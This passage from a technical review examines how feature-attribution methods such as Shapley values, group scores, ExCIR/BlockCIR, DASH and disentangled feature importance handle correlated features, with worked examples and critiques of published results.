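do-Shapley values seem to make the problem much worse, because they require the effect of setting every possible combination of features. Witter and colleagues prove that it is enough to check the features one at a time. If the effect of each feature by itself is identifiable, so are the effects of all the combinations. An analyst with 20 features needs 20 checks instead of about a million, and can run them before training anything.

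The same theorem also shows that one hidden confounder can make the do-Shapley values of other features unidentifiable. In the retention simulation, the effect of discounts on renewal isn't identifiable, because product need affects both and isn't in the data. The do-Shapley value of the economy isn't identifiable either, because its formula includes terms in which the discount is set by intervention. Yet the economy's own effect is easy to estimate, and SHAP's estimate was about right. A separate analysis is clearly the better choice here, because the company can learn about the economy without first identifying the effect of discounts.

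### Computing cost

Separate analyses also take less computation. Double ML needs two predictive models and a regression for each feature of interest. cc-Shapley, as Martin and Haufe define it, needs two models for every set of other features, and with 20 features there are 524,288 such sets for each feature. They say that this doesn't scale, and leave faster approximations to others.

Jung and colleagues' original approach to do-Shapley values requires a separate formula for each set of features, and models to estimate its terms. Parafita and colleagues instead train one causal model of the whole dataset and use it to simulate every intervention. In tests on 30 simulated datasets, models that fitted the data better generally produced more accurate scores, and a simple linear model did badly. Explaining a single case with 100 features and linear effects took about 21 minutes, using 1,000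 random orders of the features.

Calculating the scores can take less computation partly because some interventions make others redundant. If A affects the outcome only through B, setting A changes nothing once B is set. Witter and colleagues use this to calculate exact scores. For d features, the number of sets they have to evaluate ranges from roughly d, when the features form a chain, to 2^d, when every feature affects the outcome directly. In 156 real datasets, with graphs inferred by an algorithm, the number was often well below 2^d. But the method doesn't reduce the number for explaining a model that takes every feature as an input, because each input then affects the prediction directly.

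## The view that correlated features should be scored as a group

Causal Shapley values require a graph to determine how correlated features share credit. Some researchers instead treat a set of correlated features as one unit and give it a single *group score*, which avoids dividing the credit within the set.

The case for scoring correlated features as a group is strongest when two columns are identical. Suppose the outcome is Y = X1, where X1 is a standard normal variable, and X2 is an exact copy of X1. The models x1, x2, (x1 + x2)/2 and 3x1 − 2x2 all predict Y perfectly on every row that can occur. More data can't distinguish between them, so the choice depends on the training algorithm. The table gives the marginal Shapley values for a row with x1 = x2 = 1, and the permutation importance, measured as the increase in mean squared error.

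| Model | Shapley: x1 | Shapley: x2 | Shapley: pair | Permutation: x1 | Permutation: x2 | Permutation: pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| x2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| (x1 + x2)/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 3x1 − 2x2 | 3 | −2 | 1 | 18 | 8 | 2 |

The scores of the single columns depend heavily on the model, but the pair's score is the same for all four models. The pair's score only involves inputs in which the two columns match, and the models agree on all such inputs. The columns match because both hold their true values when the pair is known, and both take their values from the same other row when it is absent.

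Grouping also removes the anaemia example's reliance on predictions for pregnant men. The marginal scores for sex and pregnancy each depended on the model's prediction for a pregnant man, but their sum is 29.5 whatever that prediction is. But we no longer learn anything about sex and pregnancy separately. In both examples the group also contains every feature, so its score is just the prediction minus the average, which we already knew. A group score is only informative when there are other features to compare the group with.

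Au, Herbinger and colleagues (2021), in *Grouped Feature Importance and Combined Features Effect Plot*, give further reasons to score groups. Many attribution methods assume independent features, and nearly independent groups are often easier to find than nearly independent single features. If the groups are fully independent, the marginal and conditional versions of a group's Shapley value are equal, so the analyst doesn't have to choose between them. Groups can also match the decision at hand. For example, a clinic considering a new device wants to know what all its measurements are worth together. Grouping also saves computation, since 20 features have about a million subsets while four groups have 16.

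### Ways to score a group

Au and colleagues define five scores, all based on a model's prediction error:

- **Joint permutation:** Shuffle the group's columns together, so that each row gets all of the group's values from one other row. The score is the increase in error.
- **Group-only permutation:** Shuffle all the columns together, then repeat this with the group's columns left in place. The score is the difference between the two errors.
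- **Leaving the group out:** Retrain the model without the group. The score is the increase in error.
- **Using the group alone:** Train a model on the group and nothing else. The score is how much smaller its error is than that of a model that always predicts the average.
- **Group Shapley value:** Apply Shapley's formula with groups as the players.

In the group Shapley value, S runs over every collection of the other groups. The value function v can measure accuracy, as in Au and colleagues' work, or the expected prediction for one person, as in SHAP.

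Verdinelli and Wasserman define *group LOCO* by letting W in the LOCO formula stand for a whole group of features. For squared error and the best possible predictor, this equals the score for leaving the group out. In the exact-copy example, each column has a LOCO score of 0, but the pair scores 1, which is all of the outcome's variance.

*Owen values*, which the game theorist Guillermo Owen proposed in 1977, give each feature its own score but take the groups into account. We again reveal the features one at a time, but only in orders that keep the members of each group next to one another. A feature's Owen value is the average change in v when it is revealed, over all such orders. The Owen values of a group's members add up to the group Shapley value.

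Unless the groups are nearly independent, grouping only moves the problem of redundancy from features to groups.

### Group scores and sums of member scores

A group's Shapley value isn't always the sum of its members' Shapley values. Suppose three columns are exact copies, and any one of them explains all of the outcome's variance, which we set to 1. An analyst groups the first two but misses the third.

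| Method | X1 | X2 | X1 and X2 together | X3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Shapley values | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 (sum) | 1/3 |
| Group Shapley values | – | – | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Owen values | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 (sum) | 1/2 |

Grouping the first two columns lowered their total score and raised the third column's score from 1/3 to 1/2, only because the analyst left the third column out of the group.

Au and colleagues derive the general rule by splitting v into the contributions of single features and interactions, where an interaction is any extra value, positive or negative, that appears only when certain features are present together. Ordinary Shapley values divide each interaction equally among the features involved, while group Shapley values divide it equally among the groups involved. Both methods give a group the same total from an interaction between two features. But if an interaction involves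 three features and two of them are in the same group, those two together get 2/3 of it under ordinary Shapley values and 1/2 under group Shapley values.

The group's value therefore equals the sum of its members' values unless interactions among three or more features cross the group's boundary. Au and colleagues suggest using the gap between the two as a measure of such interactions. The gap can be zero even when these interactions exist, because they can cancel. An interaction between two features in the group and one outside changes the gap by −1/6 of the interaction's size, while an interaction between one feature in the group and two in another group changes it by +1/6.

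Adding up the members' scores is much easier than computing group Shapley values, because it uses scores the analyst already has. Nohara, Matsumoto and colleagues (2021), in *Explanation of Machine Learning Models Using Shapley Additive Explanation*, call this *feature packing*. They trained a tree ensemble on 1,714 features of 1,534 stroke patients to predict who would leave hospital with a significant disability. Ten of the features were scores for everyday activities at admission, and the credit for these activities was spread over many entries in the ranking. When the team packed the ten scores into one feature, without retraining the model, it ranked second, about level with the standard scale of stroke severity.

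The order of the calculation matters. Nohara and colleagues add the members' SHAP values for each patient and then measure the importance of the packed feature by the variance of these sums. For two features this gives

importance of the pair = importance of the first + importance of the second + 2 × covariance of their SHAP values.

In the exact-copy example, the model (x1 + x2)/2 gives each column an importance of 0.25, and the pair gets 0.25 + 0.25 + 2 × 0.25 = 1. For the model 3x1 − 2x2, the pair gets 9 + 4 − 2 × 6 = 1. Adding the two columns' importances without the covariance would give 0.5 for the first model and 13 for the second.

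### Choosing the groups

The analyst has to choose the groups before computing any of these scores. One way is to use domain knowledge to group features that naturally belong together, such as the readings of one sensor, past values of one measurement, or the yes-or-no columns that encode a single categorical variable. Analysts can also use an algorithm to cluster the features by their correlations, which is common in genetics, where there are too many features to sort by hand.

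Nohara and colleagues suggest grouping features that have similar meanings or whose SHAP values have a large covariance. But the groups found by the covariance rule depend on the model. If the model simply outputs x1, and x2 is a copy of x1, the SHAP values of x2 are all zero. Their covariance with the SHAP values of x1 is therefore zero, and the rule doesn't group the two features. Clustering features by the correlations between their values, rather than their SHAP values, would group x1 and x2 under every model.

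Verdinelli and Wasserman propose growing a group around one feature of interest. At each step, the analyst adds the feature most correlated with the group and recomputes the group's LOCO score. They tried this on simulated data in which three features had correlations of 0.95 with one another. If the outcome were one of these features, W, plus noise, the LOCO score would be about 0.07 for W by itself, 0.10 for W with one of the other two, and 1 for all three together. A group that omits one feature highly correlated with W can therefore miss most of W's importance.

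Plotting the score at each step shows where it jumps, so the analyst doesn't have to choose one correlation threshold. But the LOCO score of a group can never fall when the group grows, so ranking groups by this score favours large ones. An analyst could move a group up the ranking by merging it with another.

### The Correlation Impact Ratio

Sengupta, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Correlation-Aware Feature Attribution Based Explainable AI*, propose a score designed for correlated features, with a version for groups. They call the single-feature score ExCIR (Explainability through Correlation Impact Ratio) and the group version BlockCIR. ExCIR measures how consistently a feature moves in the same direction as the model's output:

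1. Subtract a typical value from each feature and from the output. The typical value is the midpoint between the lower and upper quartiles, which outliers affect less than they affect the mean.
2. For each row i and feature j, multiply the centred feature by the centred output to get p_ij. The product is positive if both are above their typical values or both are below.
3. Add up the products, N_j = Σ_i p_ij, and their absolute values, D_j = Σ_i |p_ij|.
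4. Compute CIR_j = ½ (1 + N_j / D_j).

The score is 1 if the feature and the output always move together, 0 if they always move in opposite directions, and ½ if neither direction dominates. The calculation needs only the data and the model's predictions, so it is fast. In one comparison, ExCIR took 0.17 seconds and SHAP took about 25.

ExCIR never changes an input, so it measures a feature's association with the output, whether or not the model uses the feature. In the earlier example with f(x1, x2) = x1 and a correlation of 0.8, x1 scores 1 and x2, which the model doesn't use, scores 0.97. Exact copies each get the full score, so ExCIR counts the credit twice instead of splitting it. BlockCIR is meant to replace the repeated entries with one.

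The direction of a feature also affects its rank. If we rank features from the highest score to the lowest, one that strongly lowers the output ranks below an irrelevant one. Recoding a column for "employed" as "unemployed" changes a score of 0.9 to 0.1.

Sengupta and colleagues compared ExCIR with six other methods by how well models predicted from only the eight features each method ranked highest. Average accuracy was 0.62 for ExCIR and between 0.73 and 0.77 for the others. On a standard simulated problem with known important features, the rank correlation between ExCIR's scores and the true importance was only 0.34. Given these results, the main reason to use ExCIR is its speed.

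### BlockCIR as an average

The algorithm for BlockCIR adds up the products of all the group's members in each row, and separately their absolute values. Over the whole dataset, this gives N_G = Σ_j N_j and D_G = Σ_j D_j, where j runs over the members. The group's score is

CIR(G) = ½ (1 + N_G / D_G).

From the definition of the single-feature score, N_j = D_j (2 CIR_j − 1). Substituting this for each member gives

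CIR(G) = Σ_j D_j CIR_j / Σ_j D_j.

So BlockCIR is a weighted mean of the members' own scores, with weights D_j. (The paper also prints another form of the score, which is equivalent for single features but not for groups whose members point in different directions.)

A weighted mean always lies between the lowest and highest member scores. Two copies that each score 0.8 get 0.8 as a group, which sensibly avoids counting them twice. But BlockCIR can't detect information that the members carry only together. In the two-coin example, the pair scores ½, the same as each coin alone, although the pair completely determines the output.

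Features that point in opposite directions also cancel each other out. If a dataset has separate columns for "employed" and "unemployed", the two have equal weights and their scores add up to 1. The group's score is then always ½, the same as for an irrelevant feature, even if the model decides by employment alone. This encoding is common and is one of the main reasons for grouping columns.

The weights also depend on the units. Suppose two members have scores of 0.9 and 0.5 and equal weights, so the group scores 0.7. Converting the first member's column from kilograms to grams multiplies its weight by 1,000 and raises the group's score to almost 0.9. Rescaling leaves the group's score unchanged only if it multiplies every member by the same factor. Standardising the columns first would solve this problem but not the cancellation.

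### Associations and the proposed fix

The 2025 paper states that "ExCIR explains associations, not causes." It also warns that the score may give too much credit to one member of a tight cluster of correlated features. For this second problem, it recommends group scores and optional *whitening*, which transforms the features into new ones that are uncorrelated with each other. Neither grouping nor whitening uses any information about causes, so the first limitation remains.

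Whitening did badly in the paper's own tests, where a measure of how well the top-ranked features suffice for prediction fell from 0.88 to 0.32. The whitened features are also generally mixtures of the original columns, so a high score for one is hard to attribute to anything that was measured.

In a test with a confounder, two features scored 0.997 and 0.999, and Sengupta and colleagues conclude that confounding distorted the ranking. Grouping these two features would not have helped, because their BlockCIR is a weighted mean and would lie between 0.997 and 0.999.

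This assumes that the test used the printed formula, which is uncertain. In the same tests, a feature with a wave-shaped relationship to the output scored 0.0046, which the paper counts as a failure to detect the relationship. Under the printed formula, a feature with no consistent direction would score about ½, and a score of 0.0046 would mean that the feature almost always moved in the opposite direction to the output.

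The test of BlockCIR used simulated gene data with blocks of correlated features. It measured how much the top-ranked features with grouping overlapped with those without it. The overlap was high, which Sengupta and colleagues take as evidence that grouping preserves the leading features. This shows that the two rankings agree at the top, but not that either is correct. If the ranking without grouping had a misleading feature at the top, a high overlap would mean that grouping probably kept it there.

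### Changed definitions in 2026

A follow-up from January 2026, *Explainability of Complex AI Models with Correlation Impact Ratio*, by Sengupta, Khadka and colleagues (2026), keeps the names but changes both definitions. Let x̄ and ȳ be the averages of a feature and of the model's output, and let m be the midpoint between these averages. The new single-feature score is

CIR = n [ (x̄ − m)² + (ȳ − m)² ] / [ Σ_i (x_i − m)² + Σ_i (y_i − m)² ].

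Writing Δ for x̄ − ȳ, this simplifies to

CIR = ½Δ² / [ Var(x) + Var(y) + ½Δ² ].

The formula contains only averages and variances, which don't depend on which feature value belongs to which output, so shuffling a column's rows can't change the score. But shuffling destroys any association between the feature and the output, so a nonzero score stays nonzero even after the association is gone. This contradicts the paper's statement that the score is zero when the two are independent.

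The paper's small example makes this easy to check. The feature takes the values 1, 2, 2, 3, 4 and the output takes the values 0.8, 1.1, 0.9, 1.3, 1.5, which gives a correlation of 0.96. Reordering the feature as 1, 4, 3, 2, 2 lowers the correlation to 0.05. The follow-up also uses other formulas for the score in its proofs and in its version for separate classes. The table applies these formulas and the 2025 formula to both orders.

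| Formula | Original order | Shuffled order |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 definition (½ is neutral) | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| 2026 main definition | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| 2026 proof that scores lie between 0 and 1 | 0.67 | 0.002 |
| 2026 version for separate classes (squared correlation, r²) | 0.93 | 0.002 |
| 2026 proofs about groups, r²/(1 + r²) | 0.48 | 0.002 |

Only the main definition fails to respond to the shuffling, but it does respond to changes that shouldn't matter. For example, adding 100 to every value of the feature moves the two averages apart, which raises the score from 0.43 to 0.9998.

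The new BlockCIR combines the members into one summary variable and computes the single-feature score of that variable, instead of averaging the members' scores as before. The summary is a weighted sum, with weights chosen to maximize its correlation with the output. In the main text, the weights must be positive or zero and add up to 1. The supplement drops this restriction, so the summary can subtract "unemployed" from "employed" and the two columns no longer cancel.

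This would be a reasonable group score if the last step used the squared correlation. It would then equal the share of the output's variance that a linear regression on the group explains, and no member could score higher than its group. It would still miss the pair of coins, because their relationship with the output isn't linear.

With the printed formula, however, the score loses all information about the group. The supplement standardises the members, so the summary has an average of 0, and scales the summary to a variance of 1. The formula then reduces to

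BlockCIR = ½ȳ² / [ 1 + Var(y) + ½ȳ² ],

which is the same for every group. In a simulated dataset of vehicle sensors, Sengupta and colleagues report group scores from 0.114 for speed to 0.428 for the driver's controls, so their software presumably computes something else. Anyone who wants to use the method should check the code before relying on either paper's description.

The supplement also acknowledges "only partial control of confounding", since a group can get credit for variance it shares with another group. It suggests first removing whatever the other groups can predict, which requires those groups to be in the data.

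## Does group scoring correct misattribution among redundant features?

Retraining a model can reverse the importance ranking of two redundant features. In a well-known dataset on breast tumours, "worst perimeter" and "worst area" both measure the size of the cell nuclei and have a correlation of 0.98. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) trained 50 XGBoost models on this data with different random seeds. The feature with the higher SHAP importance differed between models 48% of the time, close to the 50% expected if the ranking were random.

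No ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when equally good models disagree about which of two features has the higher attribution. A ranking is *faithful* to a model if it puts feature j above feature k whenever the model's attribution for j is higher, *stable* if it stays the same whichever of several equally good models one trains, and *complete* if it puts one feature above the other in every pair. Suppose one model has a higher attribution for j and another, equally good model has a higher attribution for k. A complete ranking must put one of them first, say j. If the ranking is also stable, it puts j above k for the second model too, so it is unfaithful to that model.

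The proof is short because it assumes that two such models exist. Caraker and colleagues argue that they do whenever two features play the same role in the data. If a model relies more on j, swapping the j and k columns in its input gives an exactly as accurate model that relies more on k. Training may not produce both models, however. XGBoost without random sampling of rows or columns gave the same ranking for every seed, although training on different subsets of the rows made the rankings disagree again.

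Correlated features make a ranking unstable only if they are also about equally important. In the tumour data, mean area and mean concave points have a correlation of 0.82 but swapped places only 2% of the time. In LendingClub loan records, three pairs of features had correlations between 0.50 and 0.86, and all three kept their order.

### How much credit the first feature takes

Boosted trees can also divide credit very unequally within one model. Each tree fits the errors that the earlier trees left. Suppose the first tree splits on j. It removes much of the signal that j and k share, and once j is known, only a fraction 1 − ρ² of k's variance is new. Caraker and colleagues assume that the two features win splits in the proportion 1 to 1 − ρ² from then on, and that a feature's attribution is proportional to its number of splits. This gives

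φ_j / φ_k = 1 / (1 − ρ²).

At a correlation of 0.9, the ratio is 1 / 0.19, or about 5.3. The two features are equally good predictors, but j would get 84% of the pair's credit and k 16% because j came first.

In simulations with groups of five correlated features, the first feature got between 1.3 and 2.5 times as many splits as the others at a correlation of 0.9, depending on the depth of the trees. These ratios are much smaller than the predicted 5.3, which I would treat as a worst case. Part of the gap arises because a single split can capture at most 2/π, or 64%, of the variance of a normally distributed feature, so the first tree leaves some of the shared signal behind. Multiplying ρ² by 0.64 in the formula gives a ratio of 2.1 for trees with one split, close to the measured 2.0. The correction doesn't help with deep trees. At a depth of ten, the ratio was 2.2 even at a correlation of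 0.3, where the original formula predicts 1.1.

Other models give different ratios. The lasso may drop k, which makes the ratio infinite. In a random forest, each tree is trained independently, so the ratio should approach 1 as the number of trees grows.

### How common unstable rankings are

Caraker and colleagues trained 20 XGBoost models on each of 77 public datasets and examined every pair of features with an absolute correlation above 0.5. They counted a dataset as unstable if, for at least one pair, more than 10% of the models ranked the two features in the opposite order from the majority. Of the 77 datasets, 52 (68%) were unstable, including 12 of the 34 with fewer than 20 features and 40 of the 43 with 20 or more.

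They call 68% a lower bound, because 20 models are too few to catch many pairs near the threshold. But chance can also push the figure up. By their own calculation, a pair with a true disagreement rate of only 5% will cross the threshold 7.5% of the time. A dataset with 100 such pairs would therefore produce seven or eight false alarms on average, and one is enough to count the dataset toward the 68%. The survey also counts swaps between two features that barely matter. It is good evidence that most datasets contain some unstable pair, but much weaker evidence about the top of the ranking.

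A simulation of loan decisions comes closer to what users care about. It had 10,000 applications and five correlated kinds of income, such as salary and bonus. Of the rejected applicants, 43% would have received a different main reason for the rejection depending on which of 25 models the lender used.

### What a score for the whole group recovers

Group scores avoid the impossibility by giving up completeness, since they don't rank the members of a group against one another. This is worth doing only if the group's own score is stable. The previous section showed that the score is stable for exact copies and nearly stable for close copies.

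Suppose an outcome is the average of two standard normal features plus noise, and the features have a correlation of 0.9. The three models in the table predict the outcome almost equally well. Each feature's score is the average absolute value of its marginal Shapley values across rows. The pair's score is calculated the same way, after adding the two features' Shapley values in each row.

| Model | x1 | x2 | Pair |
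|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 |
| x2 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| (x1 + x2)/2 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.78 |

Each feature's score ranges from 0 to 0.80, while the pair's score changes by less than 3%, so group scoring corrects this kind of misattribution. It also corrects the ranking in the earlier example, where a cause worth 10 points ranked below one worth 7 because two columns shared its credit. Scoring those columns as a pair gives them the full 10 points.

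The simulations of Caraker and colleagues support this indirectly. They used four independent groups of five features, with a correlation of 0.9 within each group. Features from the same group swapped places in 48% of comparisons between models, while features from different groups swapped in fewer than 2%. Caraker and colleagues recommend reporting a total for each correlated group and stating that the order within the group is arbitrary. But if two groups are correlated with each other and about equally important, the same proof applies to the groups.

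### Correlated groups and false positives

Correlation between groups can also make a useless group look useful. Chamma, Thirion and Engemann (2023), in *Variable Importance in High-Dimensional Settings Requires Grouping*, measured how often this happens. They simulated 1,000 cases with 50 features in ten blocks of five. The correlation was 0.8 between features in the same block and 0, 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8 between features in different blocks. One feature in each of the first five blocks affected the outcome, and the other 45 did not.

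One comparison used the same neural network to score a block of features in two ways. The first was ordinary group permutation, and the second was *block-based conditional permutation*, which extends conditional permutation from single features to blocks. In the second method, a random forest predicts the block's columns from all the other blocks, and only the residuals are shuffled, with the block's columns kept together. The method then divides the average rise in the network's squared error by its standard error and converts the result to a p-value.

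Both methods were good at ranking the five useful blocks above the five useless ones. The conditional method declared a useless block significant 5% of the time, the target rate, at every level of correlation. Ordinary group permutation did so more often than the target when the blocks were highly correlated with one another.

A useless block can get a positive score for the same reason a useless single feature can. The fitted model may contain a stray term that nearly cancels in real rows but not after shuffling. Shuffling a block's columns together preserves correlations within the block, but not those between blocks. Suppose the term is 0.3a − 0.3b, where a is in a useless block, b is in another block, and their correlation is 0.8. The term adds 0.036 to the squared error in real rows and 0.18 after ordinary permutation, so the useless block's score is positive. Under conditional permutation,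 the added error stays at 0.036, so the score is zero.

Conditional permutation still needs a good model. With a random forest instead of the neural network, it produced fewer false positives than ordinary permutation but still missed the 5% target when the correlations were strong. The forest explained about 80% of the outcome's variance in these simulations, and the network about 95%. Two of the group scores that Au and colleagues defined, one using the group alone and the other using group-only permutation, ranked the blocks less well as the blocks became more correlated. This is expected, because a useless block then carries information about the useful ones.

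Chamma and colleagues also applied the method to data from 8,357 people in the UK Biobank, a large health study, to see which groups of brain-scan and social variables help predict age. Most of the brain groups were highly significant, and so were lifestyle and education, even with the brain data available. Predictions were about as accurate after the non-significant groups were dropped, with an average error of 2.9 years. This is a sensible check on redundancy, although nobody knows which groups actually matter in this dataset.

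### What the group hides

In the simulation, a block counted as important if at least one of its five features affected the outcome. A significant result is therefore evidence that something in the block matters, but it doesn't show which of the five features matter.

Sometimes the data could have narrowed down which features in a group matter. If five features all have correlations of 0.8 with each other, any four leave about 25% of the fifth's variance unexplained, which is enough, given a reasonable number of cases, to work out which feature the outcome depends on. Grouping exact copies loses nothing because the data can't distinguish them, but grouping features with a correlation of 0.8 discards information that someone choosing which blood test to pay for would want.

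Group scores can also hide strong contributions that point in opposite directions. Bosschieter, França and colleagues (2025), in *The Most Important Features in Generalized Additive Models Might Be Groups*, studied this for additive models. They score a group by adding its members' contributions in each row and averaging the absolute value of the total:

I_G = average over rows of | f_1(x_1) + … + f_k(x_k) |,

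where f_1 to f_k are the curves for the group's features.

Group scoring needs no retraining, and the groups may overlap. A group's score can never exceed the sum of its members' scores. In the first experiment, with a million rows and one duplicated feature, each copy got half the credit and the pair correctly got all of it.

Two further experiments used features with opposite effects on the outcome, which was 1 whenever x exceeded z. When x and z were independent, the pair scored slightly higher than either feature alone. When they were strongly positively correlated, the pair scored lower than either one, and its score approached zero as the correlation approached 1. Yet x and z completely determined the outcome in every case. Bosschieter and colleagues suggest a real example in which age raises a patient's risk, medication lowers it, and older patients take more medication.

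The size of the effect is easy to work out for two standard normal features that enter a model with equal weights.

| Correlation | Either feature alone | Pair, model x + z | Pair, model x − z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 1.13 | 1.13 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 1.38 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 0.80 | 1.56 | 0.36 |

The 0.36 correctly describes how much the pair moves the predictions for the patients in the data, but it would mislead someone who used group scores to decide which features are safe to ignore. An analyst can catch this problem by checking whether any group scores lower than one of its members.

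Bosschieter and colleagues also tried the score on medical data. In one study, they used 154 features in nine groups to predict symptoms of depression in 521 adolescents. Five of the groups scored higher than the best single feature. The top group, life events and trauma, contains 12 closely related counts, such as the number of negative events outside the person's control. Only five of the group's features ranked among the top 20 individual features, so an analyst who looked only at single features could easily have underrated the group.

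In the same study, a model with only the top three groups was nearly as accurate as one with all nine, although the other six had substantial scores. Those six mostly repeat information in the first three, and a group's score doesn't show this. The order also varied by method. Tests of reasoning and memory came third by this score, fifth by group permutation and seventh in an earlier analysis of the same data.

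### Group size and membership

The obvious rules for combining the scores of single features are to take the sum, the mean or the maximum, and Chamma and colleagues point out a weakness in each. The sum favours large groups, the mean penalises groups in which only a few features matter, and the maximum treats the best feature as if it were the whole group. Here are three invented groups on which the rules pick three different winners:

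| Group | Sum | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| One feature scoring 10 and nine scoring 0 | **10** | 1 | **10** |
| Twenty features scoring 1 each | **20** | 1 | 1 |
| Two features scoring 4 each | 8 | **4** | 4 |

The second group might be 20 copies of one strong signal, in which case the sum of 20 is about right and the maximum of 1 is far too low. It might also be pure noise. Average absolute scores are never negative, so even useless features get a little credit, which adds up when the scores are summed.

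Adding the contributions row by row, as Bosschieter and colleagues do, reduces this bias because noise partly cancels. Twenty independent noise features that score 1 each then score about 4.5 as a group. They say that larger groups gain no artificial advantage under their definition, which is true when the model has enough data to learn a flat curve for a useless feature. This is less certain in their second study, which predicted deaths within 90 days of a hip replacement, because only 0.3% of the 105,336 patients died, or roughly 300 people. A group of neighbourhood characteristics, such as household income and internet access, scored about eight times as high as race. Some of that gap may come from comparing many columns with one, and the study doesn't separate this effect from the real signal.

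How features are grouped matters just as much. Caraker and colleagues group features with correlations above 0.5, but they used 0.3 for a German credit dataset. The choice of threshold can decide what ranks first. For example, three features, a, b and c, might score 4 each, with a correlation of 0.6 between a and b, 0.6 between b and c, and 0.36 between a and c. A fourth feature, d, is independent of them and scores 7.

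If the cut-off is 0.7, no features are grouped and d ranks first. If it is 0.5 and features can join a group through a shared neighbour, a, b and c form one group. With normally distributed contributions that have the same correlations as the features, this group scores about 9.9 and ranks above d. If every pair in a group must instead pass the cut-off, b can join a or c but not both. Either pair scores about 7.2, just ahead of d. The correlations give no reason to prefer one pair to the other, so group membership is now arbitrary, as the order of the features was before.

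Groups based on subject knowledge don't need the cut-off, but Chamma and colleagues warn that they may lead to poor conclusions if the important features are scattered across all the groups. Clusters from an algorithm may mix different kinds of features. If a cluster contains a blood marker, a postcode and a clinic's opening hours, its score can be hard to use even if it is accurate.

### Averaging over retrained models

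Someone who needs a separate score for each feature can instead average the scores over many models, as *DASH* (Diversified Aggregation of SHAP) does. In *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) train 200 XGBoost models with random settings and restrict each tree to 10 to 50% of the features, which forces different models to use different members of a correlated set. They discard the models that predict poorly, pick up to 30 that use the features in different ways, and average their SHAP values.

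To test it, they generated data with 50 features in ten groups of five and repeated the whole procedure 50 times. They then measured how well the resulting rankings agreed, on a scale where 1 means identical. These are the results for a correlation of 0.9 within groups:

| Method | Agreement between runs | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 30 tuned models | 0.958 | 44 |
| One model with about 15,000 trees | 0.938 | 6 |
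| Average of 30 models that differ only in their seed | 0.977 | 234 |
| DASH | 0.977 | 140 |

The large model did worst, although it had as many trees as all the DASH models combined. This fits the account of boosting given above, since a longer sequence of trees gives the first feature more chances to increase its advantage. Retraining with new seeds gave equally stable results, so the elaborate steps of DASH did not improve stability. DASH was faster here, and it divided credit a little more evenly than a random selection of models did.

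On the tumour data the improvement was much larger, from 0.38 for a single tuned model to 0.93 for DASH, with plain retraining at about 0.86. All of those runs used the same patients, so the figures don't measure how much the ranking would change with new patients. In the simulation, the choice of model accounted for 41% of the variation in a single model's scores and 16% under DASH. Most of the remaining variation came from the sample, and averaging over models can't remove it.

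Caraker and colleagues also report high "accuracy" for DASH. But they define the correct answer as an equal split within each group, which is what DASH aims to produce, and they acknowledge that the result is partly by design.

An equal split is also the method's main drawback. In the example of the causes worth 10 and 7 points, a single boosted model might give the stronger cause's two columns 10 and 0, or 2 and 8. Averaging gives them 5 each, so the weaker cause, with 7 points, ranks first every time, and the ranking is reproducible but wrong. Group scoring fixes this error, and an analyst can combine the two methods by averaging the group scores of several models.

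Averages from a limited number of models are almost never exactly equal, so DASH needs a rule for declaring ties. Caraker and colleagues divide the average difference between two features by its standard error and treat values below 1.96 as a tie. For worst perimeter and worst area, they estimate that one would need about 120 models to get the order right 95% of the time. The average SHAP importances of the two features were 0.94 and 0.90. It is hard to think of a decision that depends on this difference, and reporting a tie is clearly better than training the 120 models. (They also report that disagreement about this pair fell from 30% with 25 models to zero with 50, but they had only 50 models, and an average over all of them has nothing to disagree with.)

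The method's results depend on whether SHAP values are averaged before or after taking absolute values, so the order is worth checking before using it. The paper on first-mover bias averages the signed values first, while the code in *The Attribution Impossibility* takes absolute values first. Suppose x1 and x2 are copies of the same feature and the two models are 3x1 − 2x2 and 3x2 − 2x1. Averaging first gives each copy a coefficient of 0.5, which is a sensible half share. Taking absolute values first gives each copy five times as much. Boosted trees rarely produce such lopsided weights, but linear models with correlated features often do.

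Averaging over 25 models takes about 25 times as much computing as training one. Caraker and colleagues suggest starting with five models and adding more only where the order of features is in doubt, which they estimate would take about 12 models on average. The deployed model doesn't change, but an average over many models no longer explains the one that a bank or hospital actually uses.

### Removing the correlation first

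The other rival to grouping is to transform the features until they are uncorrelated and score the results. Whitening, which Sengupta and colleagues recommended for ExCIR, stops there, and leaves the analyst with scores for mixtures of columns. *Disentangled Feature Importance*, the method of Du and colleagues, adds a step that carries the credit back to the original features:

1. Find a map between the features and an equal number of independent hidden variables, z1, z2 and so on.
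2. Score each hidden variable by how much of the prediction's variance depends on it.
3. Give each feature a share of every hidden variable's score, in proportion to the square of how strongly the feature responds to that variable.

Take the model f(x1, x2) = x1 again, with a correlation of 0.8. One possible map is

x1 = 0.894 z1 + 0.447 z2 and x2 = 0.447 z1 + 0.894 z2.

Since the prediction is x1, the hidden variables score 0.894² = 0.8 and 0.447² = 0.2. The first feature gets 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, and the second gets 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. These are the same shares we got by dividing up variance with conditional Shapley values, but this method doesn't require considering every subset of features.

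The map above treats the two features symmetrically, and the default settings of Du and colleagues approximate it. Their framework also allows maps that build up the features one at a time, and these give quite different answers:

| Map | Score of x1 | Score of x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| One at a time, starting with x1 | 1 | 0.64 |
| One at a time, starting with x2 | 0.54 | 0.64 |

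In the last row, the feature that the model ignores ranks above the one it uses. Du and colleagues describe their method as a family of measures, one for each choice of map, and acknowledge that changing the map changes the quantity being estimated.

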